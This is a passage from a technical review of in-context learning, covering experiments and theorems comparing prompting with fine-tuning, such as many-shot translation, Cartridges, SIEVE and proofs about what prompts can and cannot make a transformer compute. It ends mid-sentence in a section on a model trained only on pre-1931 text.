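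A version with one input illustrates what the study tested. Suppose the training tasks were y = x and y = 5x, and the examples in the prompt follow y = 4x. A Bayesian learner that considers only the training tasks will settle on y = 5x, the closer of the two, and more examples will make it more certain of that answer. A Bayesian learner that considers every possible multiplier will find y = 4x.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the learner that knows only its training tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it increasingly outperformed that learner on new tasks, eventually coming close to the best possible method. The effect of training on more data from the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more data per task made the model behave more like the learner that knows only its training tasks, while above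 it, more data brought the model closer to the best possible method.

A model with the lowest possible training error would have failed on the new tasks, because the best way to predict the training data is to consider only the training tasks. The mathematics in Xie and colleagues' paper assumes such a model. Their artificial text also had only five concepts, which may be why their models never learned to handle new ones, though the two experiments use very different tasks.

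The result shows that a model can do more than choose from the tasks it was trained on, and it suggests that the variety of those tasks is what matters. But every new task was still linear regression, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar kind of task. The training text of a large language model contains far more than 30,000 kinds of task on most ways of counting them, but they are much less uniform than the regression tasks, so the same threshold doesn't apply.

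Language models may not be exactly Bayesian. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold after one more example, because otherwise it should already have revised its estimate. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this requirement, called the martingale property.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the two effects of examples in real language models. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what is already in its weights. In *task learning*, it learns a connection between inputs and labels that was not in its training data.

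Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. If the labels in the prompt are random and the model still does better than without examples, the improvement must come from recognition. If the labels are meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the model can learn which one means positive only from the examples. In tests on GPT-3 and two other families of models, recognition alone gave fairly good results, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples.

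A harder test reverses the labels, so that every good review in the prompt is marked "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models still labelled reviews in the usual way, while large models could follow the reversal. Large models also learned to use meaningless labels. Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning new labels, but it strengthened their existing associations even more. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that some instructions added to the prompt improved results on reversed labels.

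*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to reversed labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. The arithmetic supports this as long as the reversed task starts with some probability, however small. If each example favours the reversed task by 18 to 1, as in the example about capitals, five examples can overcome a starting probability of one in a million.

These experiments are weaker evidence of learning than they may seem. A model that follows reversed labels still relies on its weights to tell a good review from a bad one. It learns only one bit from the prompt, that the labels are reversed, whereas learning a language from examples takes many thousands of bits.

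*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on small invented languages. In one test, each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase was a marker word followed by a content word of the matching type. The models read 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 others, half of them ungrammatical. Both models rejected every ungrammatical sentence, but GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the grammatical ones, and o3-mini accepted almost none. When asked how it had decided, o3-mini's answers often described comparing each sentence with the ones it had been shown. People learned the word order almost perfectly but struggled to learn which markers went with which content words. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning effort, so a current model might well find the rule.

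Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning. How well a model learns from a prompt therefore depends on how its training progressed as well as on what it knows.

### What hundreds of examples add

In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues tested many-shot prompting with hundreds of examples. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong gains on many tasks, including translation into languages with little available text. On some tasks the long prompts did about as well as fine-tuning, but the longest prompt did not always get the best score.

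In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) repeated the translation test in ten languages, including Efik and Oro from Nigeria, with up to 1,000 translated sentences as examples. They chose the examples either at random or by searching the English side with BM25. The table gives the average chrF++ score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when translating from English.

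| Examples in the prompt | Chosen at random | Chosen with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

With random examples, the score rises by roughly three points each time the number of examples grows tenfold, so each further gain costs more. The experiments cost more than $30,000 in fees. Choosing the examples well is much cheaper, since 50 chosen sentences did as well as 250 random ones.

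The two methods end up equal at 1,000 examples because the whole store held only 1,012 sentences, so both prompts contain nearly all of it. The small store may also explain why the scores in the BM25 column level off, since 250 well-chosen sentences may already supply most of what is useful in it. The levelling-off therefore doesn't show that the model could learn no more.

The gains varied with how much the model already knew. When the number of random examples increased from five to 1,000, the score for Oro rose from 23.3 to 42.9, while the score for Sudanese Arabic, which is close to a language the model knows very well, rose only from 44.3 to 47.5. Translation into English improved much less than translation out of it. Tamazight, which is written in the Tifinagh script, gained the most from a single example. One sentence can't teach much vocabulary, so it probably helped mainly by letting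 the model recognize which script or variety to write.

Smaller models stop improving sooner. Salim and colleagues gave two models with 7 and 8 billion weights up to a million tokens of material in Javanese and Sundanese. Scores stopped rising between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, and fell once the material filled more than half of the context. Near the limit, one of the models sometimes did no better than with no examples, so a model can't necessarily learn from as much material as its context can hold.

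Other tasks show the same limits with less material. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven models and found diminishing gains on summarising and no consistent pattern on science and symbolic reasoning. On three reasoning tasks in *From Few to Many* (2025), a few well-chosen examples did at least as well as the full set.

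The difference between translation and these tasks makes sense if examples both show the model what the task is and teach it new material. A solved science question shows the form of the answer but rarely contains the fact needed to answer the next one, so a few examples give nearly all the benefit that examples can provide. But each translated sentence may contain a word that the model has never seen.

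### Fine-tuning on the same sentences

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on their sentences. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation from English into Efik, with BM25 used to choose the examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned on 250 sentences | Fine-tuned on 1,012 sentences |
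|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| 25 | 28.4 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| 250 | 29.3 | 29.4 | 30.1 |

The original model did slightly better with 25 examples in its prompt than the model fine-tuned on the whole store did with none. Combining fine-tuning and prompting worked best, but it beat the original model with 250 examples by less than a point. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with only five examples and no fine-tuning. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between training and prompting, although Gemini may have known more Efik to begin with.

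Earlier comparisons had conflicting results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the conflict to unequal conditions, such as different model sizes, different numbers of examples or too little fine-tuning. To make the conditions more equal, they used artificial languages that no model could have seen, in which a few rules generate strings of symbols. They gave each of 18 models, with up to 13 billion weights, the same strings either as training data or in its prompt. A model passed if it gave new correct strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke the rules.

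Fine-tuning generally did better than learning from the prompt on new strings from the same language, but the two methods did equally well on related languages with different rules. Almost every model scored well after fine-tuning, while scores for learning from the prompt varied greatly between models and depended on which tokens served as the symbols. Petty and colleagues found something similar when they wrote invented languages in different scripts. A failure to learn from a prompt may therefore be partly due to how the material is written.

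### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Fine-tuning works well when the task is to handle more strings of the same kind as the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can draw conclusions from new information. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents of invented facts, either in its context or as fine-tuning data. The model usually did better with the documents in context.

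One set of documents named fictional celebrities before describing them, for example "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. The test gave the description and offered four names. The model almost always chose correctly with the documents in its context but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would have given 25%. The wrong options were names that had come after descriptions elsewhere in the training data, and fine-tuning had taught the model to favour those names whatever the question. This is another case of the reversal curse, and here the model had certainly seen the fact.

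The gap was smaller in a larger set of documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, in which invented words replaced the real ones. One document might state the equivalent of "dogs are mammals" and another "mammals are warm-blooded", and the test was whether the model could infer that dogs are warm-blooded. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right, perhaps because they could also infer the answer from related facts. Both methods did badly on categories for which the documents stated only one fact.

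The same text is more useful in the context than in fine-tuning, probably because the model can look back at it once it has the question. Fine-tuning has to store a fact before anyone asks about it, and it rewards the model only for predicting the words in the order they appear. If the document never states the reversed fact, nothing trains the model to produce it.

To remedy this, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as having the documents in context, and in many cases better. Although the model received no new information from outside, the added text increased the usable information, in the sense defined earlier, because it stated conclusions that the documents only implied, so the model could learn them through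 training.

All these results come from one model, now two generations old, and mostly from tests with nonsense words, which seem to make reading from the context harder. With the largest sets of documents, the researchers also had to leave seven-eighths of the documents out of the context because too much text interfered with the answers.

### A trained cache in place of a document

*Cartridges* applies the same idea to a single long document that many people will ask about. When a model reads a document, it computes two lists of numbers for every token in each of its layers, a *key* and a *value*, and keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to read the document again for each new word. This store is the KV cache. To write the next word, the model compares a third list, the *query*, with all the keys. It then takes a weighted average of the values,

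output = Σ wⱼ × valueⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(query · keyⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. If two tokens have exponentials of 3 and 1, the output is three-quarters of the first value and one-quarter of the second. The keys and values are all that the model uses of the document from then on.

A long document makes a large cache. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about 128,000 tokens. The method replaces this with a much smaller cache, the cartridge, whose numbers come from training:

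1. The developer chooses a size, such as 2,048 pairs of keys and values per layer, and fills them with the cache of the document's first 2,048 tokens.
2. The model reads short pieces of the document and writes questions and answers about them.
3. A copy of the model with the relevant piece in its context gives a probability for every possible next token of these conversations.
4. Training adjusts the numbers in the cartridge until the model gives nearly the same probabilities with the cartridge and without the text. The model's weights stay frozen.

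Steps 3 and 4 are called *context distillation*. The questions in step 2 are essential. When the researchers trained a cartridge only to predict the document, the model could recite it almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of question about it. With the full method, cartridges worked as well as putting the document in the context, while using 38.6 times less memory on average.

The source files of Visser's Kalamang grammar contain 484,000 tokens, far too many for the 128,000-token context of the 8-billion-weight Llama model being tested. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 chrF points higher on translation into English than with as much of the book as would fit. It did about as well as with a 60,000-token version from which people had removed everything irrelevant to translation. About 30 minutes of training on eight high-end processors therefore let the model use a book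 too long for its context.

A cartridge is hard to classify as part of the weights or part of the context. Training sets its numbers, as it does a model's weights, but the cartridge takes the place of a document, and a user can swap it for another without changing the model. Two cartridges made separately can also work together. When the researchers loaded one for Pepsi's annual report and one for AMD's, the model answered questions that needed both.

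Whether a cartridge counts as training or as a prompt matters for an absolute ceiling, which is a claim about every text one could supply. A cartridge can contain keys and values that no text would produce, so a model that reaches a target with a cartridge might still be unable to reach it with any prompt. It is therefore safer to count cartridges as training when testing that claim. The distinction offers little reassurance about what a released model could be made to do, though, because anyone who can run the model on their own machine can train a cartridge for it.

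A cartridge also harms the model's other abilities less than added weights do. Enlarging a LoRA adapter trained on the Kalamang book lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar size, the score fell only to 54.3%.

### Moving a rulebook into the weights

*SIEVE* trains a model's weights to apply rules rather than recall facts. In its main test, a model calculates the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, such as 10% off for students who spend at least $50. The developer supplies the rules and three sample questions. A model splits the rulebook into separate rules, generates thousands of questions, and decides which rules each question needs. It answers each question with only those rules in its context, and context distillation then trains the model to give the same answers with no rules in the prompt.

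After this training, Qwen3-8B calculated about 36% of the prices correctly, more than when it had all 30 rules in its prompt. It got only 30% right when the researchers left all the rules in the context while the model wrote its training answers. The training therefore did better partly because the researchers had removed the irrelevant rules, which a user could also do in a prompt. A fairer comparison would give the untrained model only the rules each question needs.

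On Kalamang, where the model had to translate into English, the chrF scores were as follows.

| Qwen3-8B, with no material in the prompt | chrF |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.88 |
| With a cartridge | 19.10 |
| After *SIEVE* | 24.48 |

The paper describes the last result as matching the score with the book in the prompt in one place, and as falling short of it in another. The cartridge did far worse here than in its developers' experiments, where scores above 30 were normal. Those experiments used Llama models, so the difference may come from the model or from how much training each cartridge received.

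Training of this kind can't make up for competence the model lacks. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training. The model writes its own training answers, so if it can't use the rules when it reads them, it has nothing useful to learn from.

### Whether a long context can replace continual learning

A language model with fixed weights improves only through what is in its context, whereas a person in a new job improves for months without keeping every conversation in mind. *Continual learning* means updating the weights while the model is in use. Researchers disagree about whether models need it or whether longer contexts and better notes are enough.

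The case for updating the weights rests partly on the limited size of the context. *SIEVE* lists the benefits as freedom from the limits of the context, better performance from more training, and "persistent improvements that survive across sessions". If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, a million tokens would take about 50 hours to read, a little more than a working week. The small models that Salim and colleagues tested stopped improving after the equivalent of one to three hours of reading.

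Xu and colleagues also prove that a model may need far fewer examples if it can train on them than if it can only store them. This matters most for skills that come from long practice, which no one can summarise in a page of notes.

The first argument for putting information in the context is practical. Lu and colleagues write that for the largest commercial models "fine-tuning is typically not an option", whereas anyone can write a prompt. A note is also easy to inspect, correct or delete. Training on new facts can damage other abilities, as Houliston and colleagues found with HellaSwag, and Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a model will often reason better about a fact in its context than about one it has just been trained on. A model can also store a year of notes and retrieve only the few pages it needs, as long as it can tell which ones those are.

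The space argument is weaker than it looks from the 50-hour figure, because most of what a worker reads in a year isn't useful later. The argument from practice is harder to answer. Retrieval can return a note about how to do something, but the coding agents given good written advice about Brainfuck hardly improved until they also had working code.

The methods that work best so far combine learning from context with training. *Cartridges*, *SIEVE* and Lampinen and colleagues' enlarged training data all use a model to read material in its context and work out what follows from it, and then store the results. *Cartridges* proposes doing this at night, when computers are less busy. If this becomes routine, a model's ability to learn from its context will also determine how well it can keep learning in its weights.

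## What theorems say a prompt can and cannot do

A proof can cover every possible prompt, not just the few that an experiment can try. Some researchers have proved that prompts can make a model do anything a computer can do, and others have proved that for some tasks no prompt works. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions about the weights, the prompts and what counts as success.

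### A model that can run any program

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the most general positive result. It shows that one specially designed transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, can compute every function that a program can compute, if it receives the right prompt. Each function's prompt works for inputs of any length and doesn't depend on the input, so it meets the condition that supplied material must come before the questions.

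The weights act as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The prompt is a program in a very small language invented for the purpose. Its programs work on two endless rows of cells, A and B. Each cell contains 0 or 1, and each row has a marker that points to one cell. An instruction can move a marker by one cell, write a 0 or 1 in the marked cell, jump to another instruction if the marked cell has a certain value, or end the program.

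For example, suppose that row A stores the number three as three ones with zeros on either side, and that the marker points to the first of them. (The paper stores its inputs in a slightly more complicated way.) This program adds one to the number:

| Line | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move the marker on row A to the right | `AR` |
| 1 | If the current cell contains 1, go back to line 0 | `A? - @` |
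| 2 | Write 1 in the current cell | `A1` |
| 3 | Stop | `#` |

The minus sign means that the jump goes back one line, and a jump of 50 lines would need 50 of them. As the model runs the program, it writes down every step:

`AR = - @ AR = - @ AR / A1 #`

An equals sign records that the model made the jump, and a slash records that it didn't. The model passes the second and third 1s, reaches a 0, replaces it with a 1 and stops, then writes out the result.

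The model doesn't have any actual rows of cells, so it has to work out what a cell contains from its own record of earlier steps. The marker's position is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. Attention, which is how a transformer uses earlier tokens, calculates averages instead of totals. After i tokens with a total of s, it can therefore supply s/i and 1/i, but not s itself. The solution is to scale this pair of numbers to length one, which gives

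(s, 1) / √(s² + 1).

The pair no longer depends on i, so two steps have the same pair exactly when the marker was in the same place. The model can then find earlier steps that involved the current cell.

The transformer has to write down its steps. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof by Hahn that transformers can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones if they have to answer immediately. Writing the steps can take many tokens. A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes the transformer up to about t log t tokens, multiplied by a constant that depends on the program. This constant can be large, since a jump across 5,000 lines takes 5,000 tokens.

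The proof assumes that attention goes entirely to the best-matching tokens, that arithmetic is exact and that the text can be as long as necessary. Exact arithmetic is a mild assumption, because Qiu and colleagues also show that the number of digits needed grows very slowly. Unlimited text is a much stronger assumption. The researchers also designed the weights themselves instead of obtaining them through training.

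The interpreter's weights contain no knowledge of Kalamang, medicine or law, yet some prompt would make it translate Kalamang as well as any program could. Another would make it behave exactly like GPT-3, because running GPT-3 is also a computation. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights contain 2.8 trillion bits. The interpreter's language has 23 tokens, so each carries at most about 4.5 bits, and the prompt would need roughly 600 billion of them unless someone could compress the weights. The theorem therefore shows that knowledge missing from the weights doesn't have to set an absolute limit on what a model can do, but the prompt then has to supply the skill as well as the facts.

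### A model that contains every function

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion by a very different method in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. They study *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the input. As with a cartridge, training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For any margin of error, they design a transformer that can approximate every function in a large class to within that margin, given a suitable soft prompt. The class contains all functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

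The construction first rounds the inputs and outputs. Suppose the input and output are each a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and each number is rounded to one of ten values. There are then 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, which makes 100¹⁰⁰ possible functions. The network contains all of them, and the prompt is an index that selects one.

When a model's weights contain all 100¹⁰⁰ functions from 100 inputs to 100 possible outputs and favour none of them, a prompt needs about 664 bits to pick one. Listing the function's output for each input takes the same number of bits. So even though the prompt seems only to activate a function the weights already contain, it has to carry as much information as it would to supply that function from scratch.

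If the weights make some functions easier to select than others, prompts for those functions can be shorter. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, this is because familiar tasks start with a higher probability. Missing knowledge then makes the necessary prompt longer, but such a prompt still exists.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on prompting single-layer transformers that must produce their output immediately. For any such network that meets certain technical conditions, they construct two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it get exactly right. The result also covers prompts made of ordinary words, since the model turns each word into a list of numbers before using it.

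Attention gives the last token a weighted average of what it takes from the rest of the input and what it takes from the prompt. The two examples end with the same token, so it takes the same thing from the prompt in both.

A simplified version with single numbers shows the problem. In the first example, suppose the input contributes 2 and the average has to be 3. The prompt must then contribute more than 3. In the second, the input contributes 1 and the average has to be 0, so the prompt must contribute less than 0. A prompt of any length contributes only one number, which can't be both more than 3 and less than 0. Fine-tuning would solve the problem easily, since the part of the layer after attention could learn to turn 2 into 3 and 1 into 0.

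An experiment on three pairs of examples confirmed this. Lengthening the trained prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning part of the layer reduced it almost to zero.

This is an absolute limit, but for a much simpler network than a language model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the construction extends to several layers. There is some reason to doubt that it does in general. After the first layer, the last token carries different information for each of the two inputs, so in the second layer it can take different information from the same prompt. A model that writes intermediate steps has even more opportunities to treat the two inputs differently.

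For deeper networks, they prove a limit under a different condition. If every part of every layer shrinks the differences between its inputs, then no prompt can make two different inputs produce the same final output. But larger numbers in the prompt can break this condition. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for Meta's LLaMA 7B, the overall size of its numbers kept growing until the error stopped falling. The theorem also concerns the exact numbers that the network computes. A model can write "Paris" in reply to two questions even if those numbers differ slightly, so the theorem does little to restrict what a language model can write.

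### Prompts made of ordinary words

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study *hard prompts*, which consist of ordinary tokens. They first show that if the designer of a transformer knows all the questions in advance and the answers have a maximum length, the designer can choose weights such that, for any set of answers, some prompt of limited length makes the model give them. The only condition on the questions is that none is the beginning of another, which a punctuation mark at the end can ensure.

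The result no longer holds if the answers can be of any length. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer has a suitable prompt for every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length can be any fixed power of the answers' length, such as its square or cube.

The proof compares a model's outputs for two questions. As the prompt gets longer, these outputs become more alike, because the question makes up a smaller share of the input. Suppose that attention can favour a token in the question over a token in the prompt by at most 1,000 to 1. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single question token can receive half of the attention. With a prompt of a million tokens, it can receive only about 0.1%. If the outputs for the two questions become the same but the correct answers differ, the model can't give both correct answers a probability above one half.

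Short prompts can't produce every possible longer answer, because there are fewer prompts than answers. With ten possible tokens, there are 1,110 prompts of one to three tokens but 100,000 answers of five tokens. If the model always writes its most likely answer, each prompt produces only one answer, so no prompt of one to three tokens produces most of the five-token answers.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt that is long enough compared with the answer will "dominate" it. The model then gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. They advise users to keep the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. This advice seems too strict for current models. The Kalamang grammar could not have improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations as it did if 100,000 tokens had left the short test sentences with almost no effect on the output.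 The theorem guarantees that a long enough prompt will dominate in every transformer of this kind, but the length required depends on the weights and may be far greater than that of the prompts people use.

They also show that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt makes almost no difference to how well the model predicts each token on average. The theorem measures prediction when the model can already see the correct text up to that token. A short prompt can still change what the model writes on its own. For example, an instruction to write in French can change every sentence of a novel. Once the model has seen a thousand words of French, the instruction helps it predict the next token very little, but without the instruction it might have started in English and continued in English.

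### Why the results do not contradict each other

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the interpreter because the interpreter works differently from the transformers that Yu and colleagues study. Its attention goes entirely to the best match, so a long prompt doesn't weaken the question's influence. It can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, whereas Yu and colleagues count everything the model writes as part of the answer.

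| Result | Weights | Prompts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | One specially designed set | Any length, with written working | Every computable function has a prompt |
| Wang and colleagues, approximation | Designed for a chosen margin of error | Soft, with a fixed length | Every function in the class has a prompt |
| Wang and colleagues, two examples | Any single layer that meets the conditions | Soft or hard, of any length | Some pair of examples has no prompt |
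| Yu and colleagues | Any transformer with ordinary attention | Hard, limited by a power of the answers' length | Some set of answers has no prompt |

Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a set of weights for which every computable task has a prompt that works. It doesn't follow that every set of weights has this property, and random weights clearly don't. A particular model has an absolute ceiling if there is some task for which every prompt fails. The theorem is compatible with such a ceiling in models other than the one Qiu and colleagues designed.

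A trained model could still gain the interpreter's abilities through a prompt that describes the seven kinds of instruction in the small programming language and then gives the model a program to run. If the model followed these rules without mistakes for as long as necessary, every computable task would have a prompt that worked for it. The model would need to know how to follow simple rules, but it wouldn't need to know anything about the program's subject.

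In practice, mistakes would soon spoil the calculation. A model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error, and a program that translates even one sentence could easily take more steps than that. The steps would also fill up the context. The model could run the program on a computer, but then the software would be doing the translation. By this argument, the main obstacles for a capable model are errors and the length of the calculation, rather than a lack of knowledge about the subject.

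### Finding a prompt that exists

A prompt is useful only if someone can find it. Yu and colleagues prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a given transformer has a prompt of limited length that makes it produce given answers, even for a single question. This means that a proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model with it, but nobody knows a method that always finds a working prompt quickly, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

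The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer. The puzzle is to set several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Each variable has its own token, and repeating the token often enough in the prompt makes the variable true. The transformer gives each token of the required answer a high probability only if the corresponding condition holds. A method that always found a prompt that produces the required answer could therefore solve any such puzzle.

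Like other results of this kind, the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and its proof uses artificial transformers. *What's the Magic Word?* found that prompt searches on real models often succeed when they can use the target text.

Someone who needs the model to teach them something doesn't have the target text, but they can search for a prompt that works on solved examples and hope that it also works on new questions. Yu and colleagues show that for this to be safe in general, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. With too few examples, a search through so many possible prompts may find one that happens to work only on those examples. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens and the search may choose any prompt of up to 100 tokens. Their formula then requires about 945,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the prompt's success rate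 on the examples is within ten percentage points of its success rate on new questions.

Far fewer examples are needed if nobody has adjusted the prompt to fit them. By a standard statistical bound, about 185 questions give the same guarantee for a grammar book chosen in advance, whatever its length. This is another reason to finalize the supplied material before the test.

### When the prompt does not identify the task

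Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a user's description of what they want as a channel that can carry a limited amount of information. The user knows what they want, but the model has only this description, which the system may shorten or rewrite.

Suppose that the user may want any of K equally likely tasks, and that at most B bits of information about the choice reach the model. A result in information theory called Fano's inequality then implies that

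probability of choosing the wrong task ≥ 1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K.

With 1,024 tasks, it takes 10 bits to specify one. If only 5 bits get through, the model will choose the wrong task at least 40% of the time. If the tasks are also different enough that no single interpretation of the prompt can serve two of them well, these errors imply a minimum loss that neither more training nor a larger model can remove.

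One example is a patient who rates pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity is a number between 0 and 1, each rating covers an interval of 0.1, and a model's best guess is the middle of that interval. This limit comes from the scale rather than from language itself. If the patient could report severity accurately to two decimal places, the average squared error would be a hundred times smaller.

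Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models are not universal problem solvers through prompting alone. They are right in the sense that any channel with a fixed capacity is too small for some family of tasks. But this limit concerns what the user communicates, so it would apply equally to a human expert or to a model with every relevant fact in its weights. The lower bound on the loss falls to zero once the prompt carries enough information to identify the task. A user who supplies a complete rulebook and asks a clear question has mostly avoided this problem, although the model may still be unable to apply the rules.

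Mguni and colleagues also prove that a loss remains if safety rules prevent the model from giving the ideal answer. For example, a medical model might not be allowed to report a high probability that a patient needs urgent care. When the right probability is high, the model would report a wrong one even if it had computed the right one, so its error wouldn't be evidence of missing knowledge.

### How much a prompt can hold

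A similar argument about capacity does apply to missing knowledge. If there are V possible tokens, a prompt of n tokens can carry at most

n × log₂ V bits.

A token chosen from 100,000 possible tokens can carry at most 16.6 bits, so a prompt of a million tokens can carry at most 16.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. At the estimated 2 bits per weight, about 8 million weights could store the same amount. A model with 70 billion weights could store over 8,000 times as much.

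Real documents contain far less information than the maximum because much of their text is predictable. If the model needed only 4 bits on average to specify each next token, a million tokens would add half a megabyte, equivalent to 2 million weights. A million tokens is about ten times as long as the Kalamang grammar, which is plenty for one language or a company's procedures, but not for everything a specialist has read.

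A prompt's capacity limits how many arbitrary facts it can supply. Suppose a model has to answer questions about 10 million invented facts, which take 7.8 bits each to specify, or 78 million bits in total. Even a perfectly compressed prompt of a million tokens could hold only about a fifth of the facts, and the model would have to guess the rest. Better reasoning could not help, because nothing in the model's weights or context would distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

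A rule can take up much less room than the answers it produces. Instructions for long multiplication, for example, fit in a few hundred tokens and work for any two whole numbers. The length of the prompt a model needs therefore depends more on the length of the shortest description that the model can use than on the number of questions it has to answer.

Nobody knows how long that description is for skills that depend on tacit knowledge. A short prompt may be enough if most of the knowledge is already in the weights, but otherwise even the largest context may be too small.

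### Why retrieval and memory loosen the limit

The 2-megabyte limit applies to what a model can read at one time. With retrieval, the model has a whole store of documents available and needs to read only the part relevant to the current question. A billion facts at 7.8 bits each contain almost a gigabyte of information, about 470 times as much as a million-token prompt can hold. But specifying which fact is needed takes only 30 bits, which fit in two tokens, and the answer takes another 7.8 bits. Real queries and documents are much longer, but they still fit easily into the context. The in-tool learning theorem relies on the same fact.

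Some questions depend on more material than the context can hold. If a model has to add up a billion numbers, it can read some of them, write down the subtotal, clear its context and continue. A model that can read and change an external memory doesn't need to keep a complete record of its work in the context. The memory serves the same purpose as the endless rows of cells in Qiu and colleagues' construction. The limit then depends mainly on how many steps the user can let the model run and how often it makes a mistake.

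Mguni and colleagues likewise suggest external memory, images and interaction as ways to get more information to the model. Interaction spreads the information over several messages. If specifying a task takes 10 bits and each of the user's messages supplies 5 new ones, the answer to one clarifying question supplies the 5 bits missing from the first message.

Retrieval helps less when a model needs many small pieces of knowledge at almost every step. To write idiomatic Kalamang, it might have to check dozens of conventions for each sentence. The context could hold all the results, but the searches would take time, and the model could make a mistake in any of them.

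## Models built to lack a subject

Most experiments on supplied material use a model that happens to lack some knowledge. They can't show how the model would have done with that knowledge in its weights, because nobody trained that version of it. A few research groups have trained both versions. Let W₊ be the weights of a model whose training data covered a subject, and W₋ those of a model with the same design whose data left it out. On a given test, the missing subject costs the second model

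A(W₊, S, b) − A(W₋, S, b).

This difference should be large when S is empty. If it vanishes for some S, that material makes up for the gap in the weights, at least on that test. But if there is an absolute ceiling, the first model can reach some score that the second can't.

Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models belonged to pairs of this kind but lacked only names. Other models lack knowledge of nearly a century of history or of a branch of science.

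### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. This text predates electronic digital computers, so it should contain no modern programs. The researchers also trained a second model, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, on web text, which includes code.

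The researchers used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, to test whether a model with no knowledge of computers could learn to program from examples. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. They tested pairs of models of several sizes, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on web text. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem and received credit if at least one worked.

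The models trained on old text solved some of the problems, but far fewer than the models trained on web text. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. The share of problems solved rose slowly but steadily with scale.

Allowing a hundred attempts makes the test lenient, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. Software that runs the programs can pick out one that works, but someone who had to check them by hand would get little benefit from such a model.

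The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt gave the function that encodes a message, and talkie had to write the one that decodes it. The central part of the encoding function is

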